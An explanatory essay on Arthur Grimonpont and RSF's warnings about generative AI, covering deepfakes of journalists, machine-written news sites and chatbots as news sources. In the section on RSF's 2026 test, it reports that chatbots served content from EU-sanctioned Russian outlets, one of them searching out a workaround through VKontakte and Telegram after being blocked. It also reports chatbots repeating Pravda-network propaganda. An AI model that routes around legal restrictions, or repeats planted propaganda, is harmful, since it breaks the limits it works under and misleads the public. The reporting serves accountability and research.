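# Arthur Grimonpont's warnings about generative AI, deepfakes and synthetic news

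## Who is Arthur Grimonpont, and what is the argument about generative AI?

Arthur Grimonpont is a French writer on algorithms and public debate. He wrote the book *Algocratie* and has worked on artificial intelligence for Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which has warned since 2023 that generative AI threatens the public's access to reliable news. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request, after training on large collections of existing material. RSF warns mainly about deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings that impersonate real people; websites that look like news outlets but publish mostly machine-written articles; and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which now answer questions about the news directly.

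RSF is a non-governmental organisation in Paris that defends journalists and ranks 180 countries every year by the conditions in which journalists work. It has consultative or observer status with the United Nations, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, according to RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* (2024).

Actes Sud published Grimonpont's *Algocratie, la tyrannie des algorithmes* (2022) on 22 November, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book is about social media and criticises recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. According to the publisher's summary of the paperback, Grimonpont, Herrmann and Jancovici's *Algocratie* (2025), five billion people have unknowingly handed a few technology companies the job of organising their social, political and cultural life. These companies make their money from advertising, so they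 build their software to hold attention. Shocking and divisive material holds attention best, so the software shows more of it and careful work loses its audience. The book calls this "la sélection par le pire" (selection by the worst), in which ignorance, lies and excess win by default over knowledge, honesty and nuance. The description of the 2025 paperback still does not mention generative AI.

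Grimonpont, a consultant who trained as an engineer, came to the subject through his work on climate change. He had founded an organisation working on climate and food production, and its long, heavily sourced study found almost no audience on social media, he told the Catalan newspaper Ara in *We're trapped on social media just because everyone else is using it* (2025). The title refers to a University of Chicago study he cited, in which students wanted about 50 euros a month to give up TikTok on their own, but would have paid about 30 dollars a month to leave if their friends left too. He takes this to mean that people stay because everyone else does, and that individual effort can't fix the problem.

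His first documented role at RSF dates from 2023. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, lists him as rapporteur of the commission that wrote the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism between July and November of that year. The commission had 32 members from 20 countries and was chaired by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. By June 2025 he was RSF's head of AI and global issues. It is unclear whether he still holds that post. When RSF published an investigation of chatbots in September 2026, The Insider quoted Vincent Berthier, who runs RSF's technology and journalism desk, but that is a separate post, so the quote is not evidence that Grimonpont has left.

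### What Grimonpont and RSF have said

Grimonpont's own statements about generative AI are few and short. The Ara interview contains three. He complained that major media outlets were making deals with AI chat companies without any guarantee of integrity or pluralism, repeating the mistake they had made with social networks. He talked about people who fall in love with chatbots, citing a teenager who killed himself after growing attached to a character on the Character.AI platform, and predicted that lifelike video characters would soon follow the text ones. He also spoke of the "liar's profit", the advantage that liars gain once the public no longer believes anything. The phrase is apparently a translation of what researchers call the liar's dividend. His example was Donald Trump's political strategy, and he did not connect the idea with deepfakes. He did not discuss machine-written news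 sites either.

In that interview, Grimonpont argued that most misinformation comes from people who sincerely believe it, like someone who thinks the Earth is flat. He said that deliberate manipulation exists on a large scale, but that the systematic amplification of toxic content is a bigger problem. A year earlier, RSF had introduced its recommendations to the European Union as a way to stop AI from becoming "a weapon of massive disinformation", which emphasizes people who mean harm. The two views are compatible, but there is some tension between them because they suggest different places to intervene. If amplification causes most of the harm, a better forgery tool matters mainly to the extent that platforms spread what it makes.

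RSF had warned about AI's role in disinformation before the Charter commission began its work. Its May 2023 press freedom index described journalism as under attack from propaganda and increasingly sophisticated fakes, aided by AI software and a failure of oversight by technology companies, according to The Star's *Tech industry allowing 'deluge' of misinformation*. The index rated the environment for journalists as "bad" in 70% of the 180 countries and "good" in eight. Those ratings cover journalists' conditions as a whole, so they don't measure how much harm AI had done.

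On the day of publication, Rao (2023) interviewed Clayton Weimers, the head of RSF in the United States, by text message for *There are virtually no guardrails*. Rao asked him for a selfie to prove his identity, then observed that the image generator Midjourney could have made it. Weimers agreed, saying that it was incredibly hard for anyone to tell the difference and that the technology was outpacing regulation. The worry was plausible in May 2023, but Weimers gave no figures for how many fakes there were or how many people they had fooled.

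### The working paper of September 2023

The fullest statement of the argument is RSF's *Challenges raised by AI regarding the right to information*, a working paper for the Charter commission. RSF uses "right to information" to mean the public's claim to news that is reliable, independent and drawn from several sources. The version that WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, republished names no author, and a closing note calls it "the point of view of its authors". Grimonpont, as rapporteur, is an obvious candidate. The paper also gives the same social media figures he used in 2025, five billion users and two and a half hours a day, but those figures circulate widely, and nothing else in the text points to him.

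The paper moves from recommender systems to generative AI. RSF (2025) later described the difference between the two in a report on AI in journalism, writing that language models do not merely change how news reaches people but are "directly affecting content production". The French version of the report, also RSF (2025), goes further, saying that the models affect production and no longer distribution. The English wording fits the 2023 argument better, because that argument covers both production and distribution.

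The argument starts with how a language model works. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). In the main stage of training, software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next words in the training text as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over an enormous body of writing. That sum does not depend on whether the writing is true. A further stage uses example answers and human guidance to train the model to respond helpfully to instructions.

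When thousands of documents repeat a fact, a language model's most likely continuation is usually true. The model is less reliable when few documents cover the subject. Suppose a reporter asks for a quotation from a little-known councillor about a local planning dispute. The training data may contain no such quotation but many from other councillors about similar disputes, so the model may produce a fluent sentence in that style and add a newspaper and date as its source. RSF's working paper describes convincing falsehoods of this kind, sometimes with false quotes and sources, that "share the appearance of logic and truth". This means editors can't rely on polished writing as a sign of care.

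The paper attributes bias to the same process, since a model tends to reproduce or amplify the slant of its training data. It describes bias as the more insidious problem because a fact-checker can look up a wrong date, but not the framing of a social problem through a loaded metaphor.

None of this comes from *Algocratie*, which discusses recommender systems that rank what people have written but don't write anything themselves. Still, as with Grimonpont's sincere flat-earther, a falsehood can arise and spread without anybody intending to deceive. The working paper also says that language models have no underlying model of reality. Researchers already disagreed about that in 2023, and the argument doesn't need it, because a model may represent a good deal about the world and still fill a gap with something plausible.

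People have long doctored photographs, but according to the paper, anyone can now fabricate high-definition video or audio almost instantly and at little cost. The paper describes synthetic content as "already close to undetectable" and reports a common expectation that generators will improve as fast as detectors. It argues that watermarks and secured provenance data would also fall short, because some tools would omit them.

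Easy fabrication may also lead people to take genuine material for synthetic. The working paper mentions this only as a possible mistake by the audience. More troublingly, people can exploit the confusion deliberately. A politician recorded taking a bribe can call the recording fake if his audience knows that forgery is easy. Weimers had said that Russian propaganda often aims to "sow enough doubt so you believe nothing at all", and Grimonpont made much the same point about Trump two years later. This strategy predates generative AI, so the paper's claim has to be that easily made fakes make it work better. The paper gives no evidence for or against that empirical claim.

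As the cost of producing one more article approaches zero, a publisher of a few good articles faces growing competition from publishers of a great many articles tuned for reach. Suppose an average article earns 50 cents. That is too little to pay a reporter to write it, but if software writes it for one cent, a thousand such articles make a profit of $490. Publishers can use the same software to test headlines against each other, tailor whole articles to search engines and recommender systems, or rewrite a competitor's reporting and pass it off as their own. An outlet that holds back may then lose ground to one that does not. The paper describes the end result as an editorial process with little or no human decision-making, which merely adds up short-term private incentives. This resembles the trap Grimonpont described for students on TikTok, because each publisher would be better off if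 all of them stopped but would lose out by stopping alone.

The argument here depends mostly on the case against recommender systems, because machine-written articles can crowd out good ones only if something puts them in front of readers. The paper quotes the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which could support the argument or weaken it, since attention was scarce long before ChatGPT. A thousandfold increase in machine-written articles might change very little if platforms rank them low, but it might change a lot if ranking rewards clicks and publishers can tune the articles to get them. The authors assumed something close to the second case because of what recommender systems had already done to human-written news.

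They were at least careful about quantity, writing that "some estimate" synthetic content may soon overwhelm what humans make. By January 2024, an opinion article in RSF's name in the Taipei Times (2024) treated this as only a matter of time, with a question about how to ensure the integrity of information "when most Web content will be AI-generated".

The last part of the argument concerns gatekeepers, the companies and systems that decide which news people see. Google Search and Google News already supplied between 40% and 75% of publishers' external traffic, depending on the region, and Google kept the ranking criteria private. A conversational search engine takes over this role, but its answers may leave readers with no reason to visit a publisher's site, whereas even an unfair list of links sends them there. The publisher then loses the advertising income or the chance of a subscription.

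The paper describes a feedback loop. Chatbots draw on journalism, both in training and in answering, but they divert readers and revenue from the outlets that produce it. With less revenue, those outlets send fewer people to interview witnesses, take pictures and sit through meetings, so the supply of original material that chatbots depend on shrinks. The worry about secret selection criteria is an old complaint against recommender systems, but the loop is new, because a social network that hides a newspaper's article does not also offer its users a substitute for it. The paper says the threat to journalism's finances arises if nobody compensates publishers for the loss, a condition that later summaries of the problem tend to drop.

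### What has dated

According to the paper, generative AI systems can take in new information only through explicit training on new data, because they do not gather facts themselves. This was already doubtful in September 2023, and it fits poorly with the paper's own discussion of conversational search. It is even less accurate now, because chatbots routinely search the web while they compose an answer and work from the pages they find. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, describes how search engines now also write their own responses from several sources and display them above the traditional links.

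When a chatbot retrieves the right article, it is less likely to fill gaps with plausible guesses, though it can still misreport what the article says. The choice of article also becomes a source of error. OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026) summarises an RSF investigation of September 2026, which found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users in the European Union reach and reproduce content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Because the chatbots passed on real publications that EU law restricts, the 2023 account of gatekeepers explains this failure, not the account of plausible text.

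The argument that chatbots depend on journalism has held up better. A chatbot with web access still does not interview anyone, so its answers about this morning's events have to rely on something somebody published this morning. Payment for that work remains unresolved. For the outlets that get one, the deals between publishers and AI companies that Grimonpont criticised in 2025 partly meet the paper's condition about compensation, but they also let AI companies influence which newsrooms get paid.

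## How much harm do deepfakes and machine-written news sites do?

Between December 2023 and December 2025, RSF identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who had been targeted with deepfakes, according to its guide for reporters, *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*. RSF (2026) reported in its February newsletter that 74 of the 100 were women.

RSF collected and studied known cases, "though not exhaustively", according to its summary on Ground News' *Analysis of 100 Deepfakes*. The guide calls the documented cases "only the visible part" of a much larger phenomenon. Victims rarely get an automatic warning and usually hear about a fake from relatives, unsuspecting viewers or angry strangers who have lost money to it. A case can enter a collection like this only after somebody has recognised the fake and told somebody else.

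OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gives the total as 100 cases. That figure is the number of people targeted. A single journalist may face hundreds of fakes at once, so the number of videos and recordings was probably much higher.

### Scams, propaganda and harassment

Forgers most often want money. They make a well-known journalist, usually from television or digital media, appear to recommend a cosmetic, a dietary supplement or an investment. Sometimes the video shows the journalist in a brawl or an arrest that never happened, to get viewers to click on a fraudulent link. Scammers often pay a platform to show the fake as a sponsored post. This fits Grimonpont's view that amplification does more damage than lying, since the platform earns money from spreading the forgery. The payment leaves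 a trace that victims can look for in the platforms' public advertising libraries, according to RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)*.

A forged advertisement showed Gabriel Mellqvist, a Swedish financial journalist, endorsing an investment platform. About 500 investors lost roughly 500 million kronor (46 million euros), according to Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom*. The advertisement also damaged Mellqvist's reputation.

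Other forgers want to change people's political beliefs. In September 2025, a Facebook video made the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides appear to accuse the government of colluding with drug companies over Covid-19. RSF's guide also describes a synthetic recording in which the Slovak journalist Monika Todova seemed to plot with a party leader to rig the 2023 parliamentary election. The recording went viral on the eve of the vote, during a media blackout. It dates from September 2023, outside the period of RSF's study.

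Deepfakes can be used to harass journalists even if nobody believes they are real. They have shown journalists as jihadists, as pigs and in military uniform during a war, and have put women journalists in invented sexual scenes. RSF says the aim is to make the personal toll of the job unbearable. It describes seeing oneself in such material as a form of psychological abuse, and RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* adds that documenting and reporting hundreds of fakes is slow and draining.

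Harassment can also move offline. In 2024, a manipulated video made the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić appear pleased to have something in common with a notorious war criminal. Legitimate media outlets shared it, nationalist politicians accused him of treason, and he received death threats. Free Press Unlimited links the attack to his position in a local press freedom organisation, so the video probably wasn't the only reason for the threats.

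Free Press Unlimited found 58 European incidents from 2022 to 2026, including his, in a database where journalists report attacks. Scams were again the largest group, with 17 incidents, while 16 were part of Russian disinformation campaigns. Five were sexual, five were political intimidation, and the other 15 fell outside these groups. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* cites an analysis of the AI Incident Database that also found people often make deepfakes for "impersonation for profit". RSF's 2024 phrase "massive disinformation" doesn't describe this kind of crime very well.

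### The fake video of RSF's director general

RSF has itself been the target of a deepfake. On 20 December 2024 it released a video in which its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, presented its annual report and said that 54 journalists around the world had died because of their work. Propagandists kept the opening and replaced his voice in the second half with a synthetic one. In their version, Bruttin appears to say that 54 journalists in Ukraine have fallen victim to the "Zelenskyy regime" and that another 167 are missing. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, identified the original video, and Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads fake about journalist rights violations in Ukraine* confirms that the original did not mention Ukraine.

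The forgers chose real material that made the first video more believable. A viewer who looked up the number 54 would find it in RSF's real report, and the real footage at the start would reassure anyone who knew Bruttin's face and voice. A second video, which the propagandists made by just putting text over stock footage, then claimed that RSF and 120 European newsrooms were suing the Ukrainian president's office.

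Bruttin told StopFake that RSF had faced "six false videos in just over six months". He took the repeated attempts as a sign that RSF was effective, and blamed platforms such as X for failing to act. The videos show that somebody thinks RSF's name is worth misusing, but Bruttin gave no figure for how many people believed them.

### What 100 cases can show

The cases RSF collected show that forgers have targeted journalists in at least 27 countries, for several purposes and with serious consequences for some of the journalists. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because that would require knowing how many journalists were in the population RSF searched and how many cases it missed. They can't establish a trend either. If RSF found more cases in 2025 than in 2024, the increase could be due to more forgeries or a more thorough search.

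Many cases may go unrecorded. Free Press Unlimited found websites with explicit deepfakes of 13 Dutch women, three of them journalists, "with relatively little effort", yet its database contained only five sexual incidents for the whole of Europe over several years.

The 74% figure also doesn't show on its own how much more likely women are than men to be targeted. That depends on women's share of the journalists at risk, which RSF's collection doesn't supply. If women made up half of those journalists, and RSF was equally likely to hear about a man's case and a woman's, a woman would be 74/26, or about 2.8 times, as likely as a man to become a target. But if women made up 60% (an illustrative figure) of the well-known presenters whom scammers prefer, the ratio would be (74/60) ÷ (26/40), or about 1.9.

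A study of politicians did calculate the share of women affected. The NGO Agora Digitale counted 138 women in the EU's national parliaments who had been put into pornographic deepfakes, or 7.3% of the women elected, according to *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* (Saliou, 2026). According to *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa* (Martínez Collado, 2026), women were 33 times as likely as their male colleagues to be victims, which implies a rate of about 0.2% for men. That ratio doesn't carry over to journalists, because RSF's cases include many scams, where a man's face may work just as well. Still, it makes RSF's finding about women easier to believe.

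Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything. UN Women surveyed 641 women in public life in 119 countries in 2025, and 6% said they had been victims of deepfakes, according to UN News (2026). More than 41% had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19% had held back from speaking out at work, Euronews (2026) reported. Among women journalists and media workers, the social media figure was 45%, according to UN Women Australia's *'The goal is silence'*. The question covered every kind of online abuse, so not all of this silence can be attributed to deepfakes. But deepfakes may also silence women who have only seen them used against a colleague.

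### How machine-written news sites make money

Forgers can also impersonate a journalist without imitating a face or a voice. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, investigated Russian campaigns that put real reporters' names on false stories. Jorge Liboreiro, one of those reporters, said the story in his name was on a subject he covers, Viktor Orbán's vetoes in the EU, and closely resembled his own writing. Another campaign created a "London Telegraph" with the typography of the real Telegraph. Generative AI has made it cheap to fill a whole website around stories like these.

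Most such sites exist to make money from adverts. An operator picks a bland name, such as Times Business News, and uses a language model to produce dozens of articles a day. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, explains that advertising companies then place adverts on the site automatically, without regard to its quality. The brands often don't know where their money goes. In October 2025, a site called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the rapper Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The article carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies.

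Illustrative figures show why this pays. If a site earns 5 dollars of advertising per 1,000 views, each view brings in half a cent. An article that costs 200 dollars to report and write then breaks even at 40,000 views, and one that costs a cent breaks even at two. If a site publishes 100 one-cent articles a day and each gets 50 views, it spends one dollar and takes in 25. That comes to nearly 9,000 dollars a year before hosting and other expenses. A day's 5,000 views would cover an eighth of the cost of the 200-dollar article.

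A site that needs two readers per article can survive without a real audience. This explains why there are so many sites, and why their number is a poor measure of their influence.

### Counting the sites

iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, found 49 machine-written news sites in seven languages in its first count. Its analysts searched for phrases common in chatbot output, then checked the results with text classification, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. At the time of the count, in April 2023, some operators carelessly published articles that included a chatbot's statement that it was an AI.

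A later count came to nearly 1,000, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 sites, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was adding 300 to 500 a month. The pace must have picked up recently, because even finding all 3,006 in the previous twelve months would have averaged only 250 a month.

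That could mean operators were launching sites faster, but NewsGuard had also changed its method. It now used detection software from Pangram Labs to find candidates, and analysts to remove false positives. Software can find well-edited machine text that a search for chatbot phrases would miss, so some of the increase may reflect better detection. NewsGuard's definition also varies somewhat, since its tracker requires strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, but the March announcement leaves out that condition. NewsGuard sells the data to advertisers and others, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. I still expect the true number of sites to be higher than 3,006, because no search finds everything.

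NewsGuard linked 358 of those sites, or about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Some of its targets are French. In *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy*, Nilsson-Julien (2025) described a group of sites that looked like French local newspapers and used AI to slant genuine news reports. Researchers believed that John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who lives in Moscow, was probably running them. The break-even calculation hardly matters for such sites, because their operator is not trying to make money from adverts.

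Much less is known about who reads these sites. NewsGuard found that 141 well-known brands had advertised on them within two months, which shows that the sites can attract advertising money but not how many people saw the pages. A site can also matter without having many readers. One called CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it. The site mainly gave other people something to cite. The 2023 argument that cheap articles crowd out good ones needs evidence that real outlets lose readers or income to these sites, which a count of websites can't provide.

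### The case against panic

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have exaggerated the danger, at least for elections. Commentators had predicted a flood of synthetic falsehoods in the 2023–2024 election cycle, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. Simon and Altay conclude that the predicted effects did not appear, and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more.

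Simon and Altay break the argument about volume into three steps. Generative AI must help people produce falsehoods more than it helps them produce reliable information, the falsehoods must reach an audience, and the audience must find them persuasive. Simon and Altay accept the first step for the sake of argument and think the second is the main obstacle. Voters have limited time, and most rely on a few sources they trust. The people who consume a lot of false material usually go looking for it, and they could already find plenty before ChatGPT, so adding more changes little unless some demand was unmet.

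The third step is hard too. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. If professional campaigns with large budgets struggle to sway voters, a content farm probably won't do much better. However, a long conversation with a chatbot may work differently from the adverts and campaign contact tested in these experiments.

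Simon and Altay argue that more realistic fakes may not help deceivers much either, because crude ones already work. Someone who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a false caption. The second fake RSF video, which put text over stock footage, fits their argument well.

Simon and Altay's case is weaker on sources. *Don't Panic (Yet)* gives the example of a poor smartphone video that has far more impact when the BBC shares it than a polished video from an ordinary user. AI can improve the picture, they argue, but it can hardly make the source more trustworthy. A forger who makes a deepfake of a journalist tries to get around this by exploiting the trust the journalist has built over years, and Mellqvist's case suggests that this can work. The deepfake deceived about 500 people, which is disastrous for a fraud but would hardly matter in a national election. I think this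 difference in scale explains most of the apparent conflict between RSF's cases and Simon and Altay's conclusions.

### The elections since 2024

The evidence on more recent campaigns shows heavy use of AI but little about its effect. Storm-1516 had targeted elections in the United States and Germany before it turned to France. Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe report in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* that it spread five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. The stories drew 55 million views on social media, an average of 11 million each, so the claim that nobody sees this material can't always be right. But one person can account for many views, some viewers may live outside France, and a view may last a second or come from an automated account. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare the opinions or votes of people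 who saw the stories with those of similar people who didn't.

By August 2026, a Russian campaign was using deepfakes against a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026). The machine-written entry classifies the campaign as a "clear harm" to democratic processes because it had already taken place and aimed to destabilise the election. This classification infers harm from the attempt, which is reasonable for sorting incidents in a database, but Simon and Altay's argument is about whether such attempts succeed.

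### Harm that does not depend on votes

Deepfakes can do harm without changing an election result. Investors who trusted a deepfake of Mellqvist lost their money, and Gruhonjić received death threats. Simon and Altay are writing about elections and don't deny these harms. RSF's warning about harm to individual journalists is based on documented cases and doesn't depend on deepfakes persuading large numbers of people.

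The claim that deepfakes damage trust in genuine footage has weaker support, though there are examples of the liar's dividend in practice. In August 2024, Donald Trump, the politician Grimonpont gave as his example, claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd. As Atlantic Council (2024) points out, thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. The lack of a reflection on the side of Harris's plane was supposedly a sign of fakery, but the plane was angled away from the crowd.

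Similarly, deepfakes were uncommon early in the Gaza war, but the belief that they were common reduced people's trust in reporting on the conflict, according to a 2023 New York Times report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy Yet*. Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants across 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If that is right, more doubt could do more damage than more credulity. But the meta-analysis does not show that AI caused the excess scepticism.

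In both examples, people doubted real events because they had heard that fakes were everywhere. Organisations that campaign against deepfakes, including RSF, help to spread that idea. Warning people about a particular forgery, such as the Bruttin video, lets them know what to disbelieve, but a general warning that nobody can tell real from fake any more, like the one Weimers gave in 2023, may make them doubt genuine reporting as well.

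## Are chatbots becoming gatekeepers of news, and how well do they do it?

In a 2024 opinion article published under its name in the Taipei Times, RSF predicted that chatbots would probably become "a primary method for accessing news in the near future". Christophe Deloire, who then led RSF, signed the article with Maria Ressa, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the media scholars Charlie Beckett and Anya Schiffrin. Grimonpont did not sign it.

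Chatbots are so far a secondary route to news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets every year, according to the University of Oxford. In 2026, 10% of them used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% called AI their main source, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Social media and video networks reached 54%, television 52% and news websites and apps 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Counting chatbots together with social and video networks raises the 54% only to 56%, so roughly four in five people who get news from a chatbot also get it from those networks.

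The survey report, as quoted by GIJN, calls this growth "fast rather than explosive". Chatbots will reach social media's present level in about 15 years if they keep gaining three points a year, or in about five if they keep growing by the same percentage each year. Two years of figures are too few to show which projection is more accurate. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, while use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States, Press Gazette reports.

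Chatbots are mostly an additional news source for people who already follow the news closely. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use them for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Use is also higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). The most common use is asking follow-up questions, but a third of users ask a chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. This gives chatbots influence over which outlets people believe as well as which ones they see.

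The 10% figure covers only standalone chatbots. Google also puts AI-written summaries above many search results, though for some breaking news it shows links to original reporting instead. Someone who looks up the background to a war may read one of these summaries and report in a survey that they used a search engine.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This designation requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, as ALIA explains.

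### RSF's test with banned Russian media

RSF published its chatbot investigation two days later. The EU had banned RT, Sputnik and other Russian state outlets from distributing their material, including online, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In June and August 2026, RSF's researchers asked chatbots in France to find material from six of these outlets.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each readily produced a full review of international news with headlines, links and verbatim quotations, but did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026). Sometimes they had already opened web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

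Google's Gemini first withheld links because of the sanctions but still gave a summary. In a later conversation it answered without objection. Vibe, from the French company Mistral, reported that it could open Vesti.ru, a site linked to the television channel Rossiya 24, but not RT, Sputnik or RIA Novosti. It then searched for a workaround and found Sputnik material on the Russian social network VKontakte and an application connected to Telegram that retrieved RT material, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Chatbots de IA sortean sanciones de la UE a medios rusos* (2026). Only Meta AI refused every time, citing the sanctions.

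The claim in press reports that "most" chatbots evade the sanctions is based on all five that eventually supplied something. The figure of three includes only those that did so without resistance. The Aristegui Noticias report, from the Spanish agency EFE, also lists a seventh chatbot, Mira, without giving a result for it, but five out of seven would still be a majority.

OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at the evidence, according to The Insider. RSF wants the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is failing in its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation. The timing weakens that charge, because the Commission had given OpenAI four months from the designation to meet the additional obligations, and they did not yet apply when RSF ran its tests. The ban on the outlets was already in force, but regulators would have to decide how it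 applies to a chatbot that fetches a page at a user's request.

Another objection is practical: RSF asked for the outlets by name, and a person who does that presumably knows what RT is and could find it anyway. Most of the sanctioned sites remain accessible in Europe, according to UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*. RSF (2024) had also found that a Google search for RT in France returned a mirror site, a copy at another address. The chatbots have added one more way around a ban that people could already evade. Vibe's result is more troubling than the others because the user did not need to know about VKontakte or Telegram, or do the searching that might have put off a casual reader.

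The European Federation of Journalists criticised the ban in March 2022, arguing that censorship was the wrong way to fight disinformation. The EU's General Court rejected RT France's legal challenge to the ban that July. In a manifesto on foreign interference, RSF (2024) called the ban justified but unsatisfactory in practice, because it allows the Kremlin to ban European media. RSF also warned that democracies could fall into their adversaries' trap by censoring malicious content.

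RSF has criticised Chinese chatbots for obeying their government's restrictions. According to its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, none of those it tested gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. The comparison with Meta AI is uncomfortable, but the cases differ. Meta AI's users learn that a law is the reason for the refusal and can read that law and argue against it, while users of the Chinese chatbots may never learn that Liu existed.

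Refusing to answer can still hinder a journalist who may need to know what RT is telling its audience. A summary of RT's coverage that identified the outlet as sanctioned state media and compared its claims with independent reporting would help that journalist more than a refusal, though it might breach the ban.

### Answers to ordinary questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, tested how chatbots answer typical news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in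 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% counts answers with a significant problem, which could include an accurate answer with a wrong citation, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Bad sourcing still matters for a gatekeeper, because readers need the link to check the answer and broadcasters need it to get visits. The companies have since replaced the models that the journalists tested in spring 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots make mistakes.

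Other audits looked for Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that covers 49 countries in dozens of languages. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian Disinformation 'Infects' AI Chatbots, Researchers Warn*. NewsGuard put each of 15 claims to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of cases.

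A person with an ordinary question about Ukraine faces a lower risk than that, because NewsGuard chose only subjects on which the network had spread falsehoods and worded two thirds of its prompts to invite them. In an October 2025 audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share varied with the wording, from roughly 25% for manipulative questions to slightly over 10% for neutral ones, according to the Odessa Journal.

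This is the best available reply to the objection that RSF asked for the outlets by name. Chatbots cite Russian state sources unprompted in about one in ten answers to neutral questions on these subjects. But a chatbot can cite RT to report or even rebut Moscow's claims, so a citation is weaker evidence of harm than a repeated falsehood.

ISD found such citations more often in answers about Ukraine's conscription of civilians. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a "data void". Suppose a user asks about a rumoured conscription raid in a small town. If no independent reporter has covered it, a search may return only a Russian state report and several copies of it. A chatbot that counts the copies as separate sources will then treat the report as confirmed. The Pravda network produces such copies in bulk and keeps sanctioned material in circulation, as the title of DFRLab's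 *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) indicates. ISD could not tell whether the network's operators are deliberately feeding chatbots on a large scale, a tactic known as "LLM grooming", because outsiders have too little access to the data.

Newer tests suggest the problem persists. In a study that Euronews (2026) reported in July, researchers put questions in English, German and French to models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. They based the questions on stories from R-FBI, a sanctioned Russian outlet. One story alleged that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. All five models cited R-FBI favourably at least once, and 16.6% of the answers treated its material in a way that could serve propaganda.

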